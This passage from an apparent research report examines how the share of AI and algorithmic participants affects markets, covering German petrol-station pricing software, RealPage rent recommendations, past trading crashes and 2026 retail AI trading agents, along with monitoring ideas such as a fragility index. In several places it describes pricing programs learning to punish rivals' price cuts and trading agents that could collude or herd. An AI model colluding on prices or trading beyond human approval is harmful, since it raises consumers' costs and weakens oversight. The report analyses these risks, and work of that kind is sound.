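In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted pricing algorithms. The estimates changed between versions of the study, partly because the method for identifying adopters changed.

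| Version | Stations counted as adopters | Average effect of adoption on margins | Effect when all stations in a small market adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 30% | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Published study, as summarized in 2023 | 20% | 15% | almost 40% |

The drafts' last column covers only markets with two stations, where the 38% increase amounts to 3.2 cents per liter. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a later talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations.

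The pattern in duopolies matches Werner's laboratory experiment. In markets with three sellers, however, the largest price increase came with the second algorithm in Werner's experiment and with the third among the petrol stations.

According to the 2021 draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a duopoly had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

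The software cannot have learned this the way the simulated Q-learning programs did. Even a station that changes its price 20 times a day makes only about 7,300 changes a year, while the programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle. The software may have learned faster because it started with historical data. Managers may also have changed its settings once they saw how their rivals responded. An authority that checked prices six months after adoption would have found nothing wrong.

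### From a local step to a national share

The petrol study shows a step increase in margins within small markets, but as with the charger shops, random adoption would smooth it out in the national average. If margins rose by 40% in duopolies where both stations used algorithms, the average margin across all duopolies would be 1.6% higher when a fifth of stations had adopted them, 10% higher at one half and 32% higher at nine tenths.

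Decisions by large brands could still make the national average jump. Aral and Shell together own or supply more than a quarter of German stations. If Aral already used pricing algorithms at all its stations and Shell then did the same, every town whose only stations are one Aral and one Shell would switch to fully algorithmic pricing at once. A single decision at Shell's headquarters would cause this, without any feedback among sellers.

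Errors in identifying adopters could hide a sudden rise in margins or make it look gradual. Suppose equal numbers of duopolies have one adopter and two, and the method misses one adopter in five. Then 29% of the duopolies that appear to have one adopter actually have two, so the average margin in this group would appear to rise by about 11% even if a single adopter has no effect. The data show no such rise. The method may have missed few adopters, or a single adopter may lower margins slightly and offset the error's effect.

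To test whether the step meets the persistence condition for tipping, researchers would need enough stations that stopped using the software after their rivals adopted it.

The market's rules have also changed since the study. ZEW and DICE's *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) describes an April 2026 reform that lets stations raise prices only once a day, at noon. Before the reform, stations changed prices more than 20 times a day. DICE (2026) reports that petrol margins rose by about six cents per liter in the first two weeks, nearly twice the effect of full adoption in the 2021 draft. Because the reform applied to every station at once, a researcher who saw only the higher margins could easily mistake them for an effect of pricing software.

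### Online shops that differ in speed

Many online sellers use repricers, fixed-rule programs that do not count toward the AI share but can raise prices even without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) studied hourly prices at five large online retailers. Some retailers changed prices once a week and others several times an hour, and the faster ones appeared to respond automatically to rivals' prices.

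An invented example shows how this difference in speed can raise prices. Ana and Carla sell similar phone chargers that cost them €4 each. If both charged €4, each would sell 60 a day. Each loses 10 daily sales for every euro she adds to her price and gains 8 for every euro her rival adds. If both set prices once a day, each charges €9 and makes a daily profit of €250.

Carla then buys a program that, within minutes of any change in Ana's price, sets whatever price earns Carla the most. For each euro that Ana adds, the program adds 40 cents, so Ana loses fewer customers than before when she raises her price. Ana's best price is now €10.18, and the program sets Carla's at €9.47. Ana earns €259 a day and Carla earns €299.

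*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) similarly explains that the slower firm has little reason to compete on price because it sees that its rival can undercut it at any time.

If Ana bought an equally fast program and both sellers maximized only their immediate profit, prices would return to €9 and Ana would earn €9 a day less, so she would rather stay slow. Prices in this example are highest when one of the two sellers has a program, whereas petrol margins rose only when both stations had one. This may be because German stations already changed their prices several times a day, so software gave its first user less of a speed advantage.

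In Brown and MacKay's model, simple algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets and make price increases after mergers larger. But the records do not show how prices change as more sellers adopt repricers, partly because the number of users is so uncertain. The Amazon estimate cited earlier dates from 2015. Adams, Fang and colleagues use online job postings to infer American firms' adoption of AI pricing. The postings show which firms are hiring for it, but not how much of any market their software controls.

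### Landlords who share a supplier

Many American landlords get rent recommendations from the same company, RealPage. Independently trained pricing programs have to learn that rivals will punish a price cut. A shared supplier can skip this step because it can recommend the rents that a single owner of all its clients' buildings would charge.

Whether pricing software recommends competitive or coordinated rents depends on how many tenants it predicts a landlord will lose by raising the rent. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses an estimate that demand for a typical building's apartments falls by about 4.8% if that building alone raises its rent by 1%. If all buildings raise their rents by 1%, the estimated fall is only 1.9%, because tenants cannot avoid the increase by moving next door. Software recommends competitive rents if it uses the first number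 and coordinated rents if it uses the second. Calder-Wang and Kim say in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026) that it is unclear which approach RealPage's software takes.

This kind of coordination can begin when a supplier gains its second client. Suppose a neighborhood has ten similar buildings, and when one raises its rent, eight of every ten tenants it loses move to the other nine. Some buildings use a supplier that maximizes their joint profit, and the rest each maximize their own. If demand is linear, profit margins per apartment compare with the competitive level as follows.

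| Buildings that use the shared supplier | Their margin | Other buildings' margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | +5% | +1% |
| 5 of 10 | +30% | +8% |
| 8 of 10 | +90% | +34% |
| 10 of 10 | +200% | – |

The effect steepens but has no threshold. The number of suppliers also matters a great deal. If all ten buildings used software but were split evenly between two suppliers that did not coordinate, margins would be 42% above the competitive level instead of 200%, even though the AI share of buildings would be 100% in both cases.

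Landlords have an incentive not to become clients. With five clients in the example, each client's total profit is 10% higher than under competition, while each other building's is 17% higher. But better forecasts may be reason enough to buy the software, and clients seem to follow its recommendations. According to Calder-Wang and Kim, managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of those RealPage makes.

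The petrol stations may also have shared a supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov propose a census of petrol-pricing software to find out whether margins rise because rivals use algorithms or because they use the same one. The one-year delay fits learning better than deliberate coordination by a supplier, because coordination could have started immediately.

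### Rents and the spread of software

Calder-Wang and Kim studied about 37,000 apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify adopters of pricing software. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings, containing 34% of the apartments, used such software. Nearly all of these buildings used RealPage's YieldStar or its competitor LRO.

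Higher rents alone would not show coordination, because the software may simply react faster to the market. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, adopters charged less than similar non-adopters and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighborhoods with different shares of adopters to separate coordination from faster reactions. As that share rises, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction if the software only speeds up reactions, but rents should rise and occupancy fall if it coordinates landlords. In the records, rents rose and occupancy fell, but only as more neighbors used the same product. The spread of the other product had no significant effect.

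This pattern suggests that the supplier's local share matters more than the AI share, but it is not conclusive because costs may also have risen faster in neighborhoods with more adopters. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a model of how tenants choose apartments in ten cities and tested which kind of pricing fit the data better. For users of the same product, joint profit maximization fit better than competition, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. In their conference slides, they stress that this is not forensic evidence of collusion.

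The size of the effect is uncertain. Their paper of 18 February 2026 estimates that coordination adds $25 a month to the average adopter's rent, while their slides from six days later give $53. These amounts are about 2% and 4% of the average rent in the ten cities. The effect may be this small because about 95% of the apartments were occupied. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from its neighbors, so there is less competition for coordination to remove.

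*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a higher figure. It estimates that coordination cost tenants in buildings with the software an average of $70 a month in 2023. Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024) reports that the figure was $181 in Atlanta. RealPage's software sets prices for nearly a quarter of apartments in multifamily buildings nationwide, and for more than half in Atlanta and Dallas, according to Popular Information's *AI costs American renters*.

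These estimates cannot be used to identify a threshold, because the Council assumed how the cost changes with the share of apartments using the software. It drew a straight line between the two demand estimates, so a market with half of its apartments on the software falls halfway between them. Combined with the textbook formula for a profit-maximizing price, this assumption implies that rents are 5% above the competitive level when a quarter of apartments use the software, 13% when half do and 64% when all do. The resulting curve would be smooth even if actual rents jumped at some share.

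*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) describes a consensus that pricing software raises rents above competitive levels, although studies differ on how much and why. The Council's calculation adds little independent support because it takes its demand estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. Pooling landlords' data can also change rents without coordination. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the effect of shared data from that of coordination.

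### When the supplier changes but the share does not

RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, which gave one company more than 95% of adopters without changing the share of apartments priced by AI. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. But the two products kept separate databases and landlords kept using the same software, so the finding doesn't show that having fewer suppliers is harmless.

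A proposed settlement between the US Department of Justice and RealPage may provide a better test. The department sued the company in 2024, and under the settlement, proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data when its software recommends rents and must remove features that limit price decreases. If landlords keep using the software and rents fall in neighborhoods where it is common relative to other neighborhoods, the pooled data or the removed features were probably keeping rents high, since the share of landlords using the software would not have changed.

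## Records of automated trading in financial markets

Stock markets automated decades before landlords did, and after several crashes investigators reconstructed who had sold and when. Most of the programs in these records followed fixed rules, so they do not count toward the AI share. The records are still the best evidence of how much of a market similar programs must control before their trading can move the market suddenly.

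### October 1987: a small share of capital

Portfolio insurance was a loss-limiting rule like the one in Kohli's formula. Funds that followed it usually sold index futures (contracts whose value follows the whole market) instead of stocks. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the US government, found that a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall.

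Capital managed under portfolio insurance rules more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion. The market showed little sign of trouble, as prices rose until August and volatility before October was not high by historical standards. Portfolio insurance even helped push prices up, because pension funds bought more stock believing they could sell it quickly.

On 14 October 1987, prices began to fall after poor trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By the close on Friday the 16th, the market was down 10%. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining stocks on Monday. That Monday, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of 1929.

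The insurers' share of the market depends heavily on what one counts. The first and third figures below are this report's calculations from the task force's totals.

| What one counts | Portfolio insurers' share |
|---|---|
| Value of all American stocks | 2% to 3% |
| Stock sales on the New York Stock Exchange, 19 October (three insurers) | almost 10% |
| All trading in S&P 500 futures, 19 October | about 21% |
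| The same, without market makers | over 40% |

Three insurers sold $2.8 billion of the $4 billion in futures. Other investors added to the selling. Some traders could work out what sales the models would soon require, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices.

The insured capital was probably too small to cause a runaway fall alone. In the earlier example of Kohli's formula, selling 1% of the market lowers the price by 5%. At that price impact, if investors with 2% to 3% of capital follow a rule to sell a fifth of their portfolios after a 10% fall, the loop gain is only 0.2 to 0.3, which would deepen the fall to between 12.5% and about 14%. For the gain to reach 1, price impact would have to be three to five times as strong, or other investors would have to join in. Both may have happened in part, since buyers withdrew and traders sold in anticipation.

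### How much did the rules matter?

The staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, disagreed that automated selling had caused the crash. Their *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributes the crash to a massive change in how investors saw the market. Portfolio insurers and similar hedgers sold futures all through Monday, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls. Fund managers told the staff that they would have sold stocks directly if they had not been able to sell futures.

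Prices also failed to recover once the selling pressure eased. The Dow fell 508 points on 19 October and had regained a net 55 points by the close on 26 October. If forced selling had been the main cause of the fall, prices should have bounced back further.

The argument from timing is weaker, because traders who sell ahead of the insurers can make prices fall before the insurers' own orders arrive. Tuesday's events also support the task force's view. When the Chicago exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures, most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed cheap futures that had drawn buyers away from stocks, and companies were announcing plans to buy back their own shares, so the insurers' absence may not explain all of the rebound. The rules probably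 made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody can say by how much.

People also limited the selling under these rules. According to the task force, the models called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode, but its daily figures for actual sales add up to only about $10 billion by Monday's close. Some insurers could not sell fast enough, but the CFTC staff also found that many firms abandoned their plans or cut their required sales. Agents that trade without human approval might have kept selling.

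### August 2007: the same positions

Similar programs can also crash a group of stocks while the wider market stays fairly calm. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose stocks suffered sudden losses. Such funds buy stocks that their models rate as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so market-wide rises and falls normally have little effect on them.

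In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys stocks that have recently done poorly and bets against those that have done well. It lost 6.85% between 7 and 9 August and regained 5.92% on the 10th. Funds that traded with borrowed money would have lost several times as much, and funds that sold on the 9th missed the recovery.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Its sales lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned, and their losses led them to sell too. This could happen as long as the funds' models had chosen many of the same stocks, even if the funds ran different programs and did not know about each other. Shared opinions caused similar crowding in Kohli's simulation.

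This explanation rests mainly on price data, because hedge funds do not publish their trades. The episode therefore does not show what share of capital was enough to set off the selling.

### May 2010: a large share of volume

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Wang and Saxena note that this "flash crash" briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in value. By then, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold a position for long, accounted for a large part of trading.

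A joint inquiry by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fall to a single large order placed when markets were already unsettled. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first and then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total trading volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

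The exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual stocks had shut down or withdrawn because the price movements looked like errors. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records that identify each account in the futures market. Only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts belonged to high-frequency traders. Their share of trading volume fell from about 34% over the three days before the crash to about 29% on the day itself. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with other traders for the few remaining buyers.

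### Is there an all-machine market?

Johnson and colleagues, who proposed the robot phase transition that Cartlidge and Cliff looked for in the laboratory, searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. An event counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about 15 per trading day.

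The statistical pattern of sizes changed for crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. Johnson and colleagues noted that even a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to realize that a king is in danger, and concluded that the all-machine market begins at about these timescales. In their model, which resembles the minority game, when many programs must choose from a few simple strategies, large groups of them act alike and the price jumps.

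The records do not include the traders' identities, so the presence of machines on both sides is an inference from speed. Golub, Keane and Poon offered another explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, tracing about two thirds of the events they studied to a type of order that can use up all the offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A person's decision to sell a large holding can trigger such an order, and the price then moves faster than anyone can react. If this is the main cause, the events depend more on trading rules and on how many exchanges share the market than on crowds of similar programs.

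Brogaard and colleagues studied sudden price movements over ten-second periods, using data that identified high-frequency traders. On average, these traders dampened a sharp move in a single stock by trading against it, but they added to the movement when several stocks moved at once. A market can therefore run almost entirely on high-speed automated trading without being unstable, but the traders that stabilize it may all stop doing so at once in a wider shock.

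Johnson and colleagues did not compare different shares of machine trading, so even if they are right, their result provides no critical share.

### Why capital and volume point in different directions

Portfolio insurers held 2% to 3% of the stock market's value in 1987 and contributed to the market's worst day. High-frequency traders made a third of futures trades in an ordinary week of 2010. That year, the SEC noted that estimates of their share of American stock trading were typically 50% or higher. Markets were orderly on most days at that level of automation.

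The difference lies in how the programs traded. A high-frequency trader that buys now will usually sell soon afterwards, so its orders largely cancel out over a few minutes. While prices were falling, every portfolio insurer only sold. To judge the risk, an observer would therefore need to know how much the programs would sell, on balance, after the same piece of news, which cannot be worked out from their share of volume.

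The 1987 crash does not establish that 2% or 3% of capital is a dangerous level in general, since researchers study that year for its crash. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites estimates that up to $2 trillion follows some form of volatility management, which also involves selling when markets become turbulent. That capital has not produced another day like 19 October. Later crashes may have been milder because these rules vary more, because markets are deeper or because exchanges now pause trading. Automated programs are also not necessary for a crash, since people sold at the same time without them in 1929.

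The orderly record of high-frequency trading offers only modest reassurance about language-model traders. High-frequency firms compete to find prices that are slightly wrong, which gives each a reason to trade differently, but two savers who ask the same model about the same news have no reason to differ. A language-model trader that holds shares for weeks and sells them in a panic would behave more like a portfolio insurer than a high-frequency trader, even if it accounted for very little volume on a normal day.

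### AI traders in late 2026

The clearest figures on AI traders are counts of accounts. In May 2026, the broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for these agents, which were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per account a day, but many may be requests for prices or research, so the figure does not measure trading volume.

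Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that millions of users will be able to choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of users with access is a poor indicator of how many will use an agent. An agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, and customers have to approve each trade unless they change the default setting.

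The announcement doesn't give the total capital in these accounts, but a comparison with 1987 suggests it is small. To reach even $60 billion, 150,000 accounts would need to average $400,000 each, before adjusting for inflation or the stock market's growth.

Many more investors take advice from AI and then place their own orders. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites a March 2026 Investing.com survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% of respondents used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them for help with portfolio decisions. Neither figure means that an AI placed the trades. Still, people who follow similar advice can herd, and a count of agent accounts would not include them. The same paper reports that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, though investors may choose different chatbots from other users.

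Professional investors use AI widely but seldom let it trade alone. Nearly half of surveyed firms regularly use generative AI, according to *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026). In November, institutional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. Bond traders quoted in *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility* (Barnes, 2026) cite their legal duty to clients as a reason for caution.

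Some managers expect faster change. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, by Almazora (2026), describes large American banks that are giving agents roles in trading and wealth management. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, one executive wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents and two human specialists.

Large hedge funds still seem to use language models for research but not to let them make trading decisions on their own. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* finds that Man Group, D.E. Shaw and Bridgewater do not let the models generate buy and sell signals independently. Man Group does have a system that invents, codes and tests trading ideas, according to the CFA Institute. The institute also reports that BlackRock's Aladdin software runs risk analysis and rebalancing for more than $21 trillion. That figure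 measures how much capital depends on one supplier's software, and counting it as AI-managed would greatly exaggerate the AI share.

Professional trading desks may also switch off their software in a crisis. In The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*, the head of equity trading at the asset manager Pimco says this is the first thing to do when volatility is high. Switching off the software would stop automated selling, as happened when insurers abandoned their models in 1987, but it would also remove automated buyers, whose withdrawal in 2010 left some shares almost without a price.

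Retail agents may have no such supervisor, and some product choices could make them act alike. Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which encourages customers to pick the same one. It also plans a feature called Loops, which repeats a standing instruction around the clock. One example Robinhood gives is an agent that checks the market every morning and trades if certain conditions hold. If many customers choose the free model and a similar morning routine, their agents could place orders at the same time, even though each customer set one up independently.

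## What to monitor while adoption is gradual

Two markets with the same share of AI participants can differ in how much the agents trade, whether they trade in the same direction, and how far prices move when they do. An authority tracking trading agents like Robinhood's might still begin with that share, because it is easy to report and explain.

### Forecasting losses in 240 simulated markets

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* compares the AI share of capital with other possible warning signs. Kohli ran 240 versions of his simulated stock market for five years each. Every version had a random AI share, set of model providers, mix of selling rules and level of trading. He measured the warning signs in the first half of each run and used them to predict the tail loss (the rare, severe fall that the agents' trading causes) in the second half. He fitted the predictions on 160 markets and tested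 them on the other 80.

In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means doing no better than predicting the same loss for every market.

| Warning sign | Score in the test markets | Average error (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 | 39 |
| Fragility index without its feedback term | 0.56 | 39 |
| Variability of the agents' combined orders | 0.35 | 49 |
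| AI share of capital | 0.23 | 51 |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 0.12 | 55 |
| Correlation between agents' orders | 0.01 | 60 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 | 59 |

The fragility index predicts much better than the AI share, but its average error is still large compared with the median loss of 87 basis points. The scores also depend on how widely Kohli let each feature vary. If the AI share had varied more from market to market and the selling rules had varied less, the AI share would have been a better predictor.

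Markets whose agents had more similar opinions tended to have slightly smaller tail losses, because opinions mostly move money from one stock to another. Similar opinions were therefore less dangerous than their lack of variety suggests. If the average correlation between agents' opinions is *r*, then *N* agents have opinions only as varied as those of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) independent investors. With a correlation of 0.5, a million agents are equivalent to two independent investors. Kohli gets almost exactly two from the chatbot market shares of September 2026, and even an equal split among a very large number of providers would raise that only to 3.5.

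### What the fragility index measures

The index combines the size of the agents' joint trades with the market's response to them:

index = 10,000 × *Y* × *v* × √*q* / (1 − *g*)

- ***q*** is the variability of the agents' combined net orders (purchases minus sales). It is the standard deviation of the daily total, as a fraction of a normal day's trading volume.
- ***v*** is the daily volatility of the stock market.
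- ***Y*** is a price-impact coefficient, which brokers and authorities can estimate from records of past trades.
- ***g*** is the loop gain, or the strength of the feedback between falling prices and selling.

Suppose *Y* is 1, daily volatility is 1%, and the agents' net orders are typically 4% of a day's volume. Without feedback, the index is 10,000 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 20. If net orders grow to 16% of volume, the index doubles to 40.

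An authority can estimate the loop gain by multiplying how much the agents sell after prices fall by how much their selling lowers prices. If they sell an extra 2% of a day's volume after a 1% fall, and selling 1% of a day's volume lowers prices by 0.1%, the gain is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The index then rises from 20 to 25.

In the simulations, tail losses rose about in proportion to the index. An authority could therefore convert the index into an expected loss in basis points and compare that with the largest fall it is willing to tolerate.

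The feedback term did not improve the forecasts, because flattening price impact kept the loop gain small in these markets. Yet this term is the part of the index that should rise sharply as a market nears its critical share. An index can therefore rank markets successfully when they are far from that point and still fail to warn of tipping.

The simulation may also overstate how well the index tracks losses, because both use the same square-root rule for price impact. Nobody has tested the index on real trading, since records of AI agents' combined orders do not yet exist at scale. Kohli recommends recalculating the index's relationship to losses once they do.

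### Why ordinary volatility stays flat

Authorities already track volatility, but in Kohli's market it hardly changes even when agents manage 15% of capital. The agents do most of their damage on a few days, so an annual average hides it. Suppose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1.20% over a year of 250 trading days, and the agents turn one fall of 4% into a fall of 6%. The standard deviation for the year rises only to 1.23%, a change too small to notice.

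### Counting agents' orders

To calculate the index, an authority needs the agents' combined orders across all brokers, so brokers would have to mark which orders come from agents. Robinhood could do this easily because its customers' agents trade from dedicated accounts. But no broker can mark the orders of people who ask a chatbot for advice and then trade by hand.

Brokers may also be unwilling or unable to share their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each broker add up its own clients' orders and that encryption software combine the totals, so the authority sees only the sum for the whole market. The software would add random noise to protect individual clients.

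The noise matters less when there are more clients. Kohli tested this with an automatic limit on the agents' trading that takes effect when their combined orders get too large. With 10 million clients, the limit worked as well as it did with exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the share of days on which it took effect rose by 23 percentage points. A looser privacy setting cut the increase to about 3 points. Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts are much closer to the smaller number, so an authority that started now would have to accept either weaker privacy or more false alarms.

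### Counting markets where every seller is automated

For product markets, an authority needs to know which sellers compete with each other. The German petrol results suggest counting the local markets in which every seller uses a pricing algorithm. Laboratory and simulation results also suggest counting markets in which only some sellers use one. Prices in Werner's three-seller laboratory markets rose most when a second algorithm was added, and prices in Xu's simulations rose with the first.

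A useful register would list each seller's location, owner, pricing software and supplier, with the dates it started and stopped using the software. It would also record whether the software learns or follows fixed rules, and how often people overrule it. The authority could then combine this with price records like those that German petrol stations already have to file.

Inferring adoption from price patterns, as Assad and colleagues had to do, is a poor substitute for observing it directly. If a method correctly identifies 80% of adopters and its errors are independent, it recognizes 64% of fully automated markets with two sellers, 51% of those with three and only 33% of those with five. The count is less accurate in larger markets, where full automation takes longest to arrive.

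A register could also list the markets where all but one seller has automated its pricing. An authority could record prices and margins there before the last seller adopts, then keep tracking them for at least a year afterwards, because German petrol margins took about that long to start rising.

### Harrington's test for a coordinated supplier

When competitors buy pricing software from the same company, a competition authority may want to know whether they agreed to do so. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, proposes checking whether the average price charged by the software's users rises as more of their competitors adopt it. His model predicts a rise if the sellers coordinated adoption, but not if each decided alone.

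The second prediction is surprising, but it follows from how much a seller will pay for the software, which is at most the profit the software adds. If the software keeps clients' prices high, a seller who doesn't buy it can undercut them. High prices therefore raise the profit from staying out by more than the profit from buying, so the supplier has to lower its fee. The supplier earns more if the software charges more when demand is strong and less when demand is weak, while keeping the average price at the competitive level.

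If sellers agree to adopt the software only together, one seller's refusal leaves them all without it, so no seller can stay out and profit by undercutting the software's users. The supplier can then charge the most by maximizing its clients' joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

The next table uses Harrington's formulas to calculate average prices in the earlier charger example. Chargers still cost €4 each and sell for €9 under competition, but there are now many sellers instead of two.

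| Share of sellers using the software | Users, independent adoption | Users, coordinated adoption | Other sellers, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €9.00 | €9.66 | €9.09 |
| 50% | €9.00 | €10.82 | €9.45 |
| 75% | €9.00 | €13.09 | €10.36 |
| 100% | €9.00 | €19.00 | – |

Coordinated prices rise slowly at first because sellers without the software can still undercut those who use it. This would make the test hard to apply early on, when a price increase of a few percent could easily have other causes.

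An authority would need to know who adopted the software and when, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. Adoption would also have to vary over time or between places. The test does not work in duopolies, because coordinated adoption there always means both sellers adopt. With three sellers, the authority could compare markets where two use the software with markets where all three do.

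The order in which sellers adopt the software can distort the test's results. If high-cost sellers adopt first, adopters' average price may fall as lower-cost sellers join, which would hide an agreement. If sellers adopt where demand or costs are already rising, prices may go up without an agreement. The results are not distorted when the order depends on differences in installation cost or on delays because the supplier has too few installation staff.

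A more serious problem is that the software in the model responds only to demand, so it cannot learn to punish a rival's price cut, as Q-learning programs do. If sellers adopted such programs independently, prices could still rise with adoption, and the test would wrongly suggest an agreement. Harrington cites the German petrol study as a successful trial of the test, but the delay before margins rose there fits learning at least as well as it fits an agreement. Comparing suppliers, as Calder-Wang and Kim did with rents, might help to distinguish the two explanations.

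Harrington offers the test as one piece of circumstantial evidence. It could help an authority choose which cases to investigate, or help a lawsuit survive a motion to dismiss in an American court. For Europe, he connects it to the 2016 *Eturas* case, in which a travel-booking website told agencies that it had capped their discounts. The European Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part, unless they had distanced themselves, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Harrington argues that sellers who knowingly buy software designed to reduce competition are more culpable than those agencies, because nobody imposed the software on them.

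Suppliers could try to pass the test by keeping prices from rising with adoption. But this would make the software less profitable for the colluding sellers, so Harrington expects the test to keep some of its power even after suppliers know about it.

### What authorities have said and done

The Bank of England has become more concerned about trading agents. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026, the committee expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*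 (2026).

Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI risks. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in a letter. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations and would test for herding.

In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same trigger could make prices more volatile under stress. Authorities therefore have to ask whether they can observe and contain the agents' combined behavior, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

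The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets of language-model traders and learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that the work could also examine whether agents' goals should include public-policy objectives, and whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She did not name a share of AI participants at which the Bank would act.

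Breeden also said in the speech that current regulatory frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically approve everything they do. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes this as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

In November 2026, the Bank of England published another speech by Hall, *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that markets depend on. The Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, as reported in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous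 financial AI* (2026).

International work is at an earlier stage. Breeden notes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries, opened a consultation in June on sound practices for adopting AI. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks. Sound practices at each firm would not by themselves show what all the agents are buying and selling, which is the main input to the fragility index.

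Disclosure laws for product prices have a different purpose. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The law does not require a petrol station that charges every driver the same price to disclose its pricing software. An authority also could not learn from a notice to shoppers which competitors share a software supplier.

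### Choosing among the remedies

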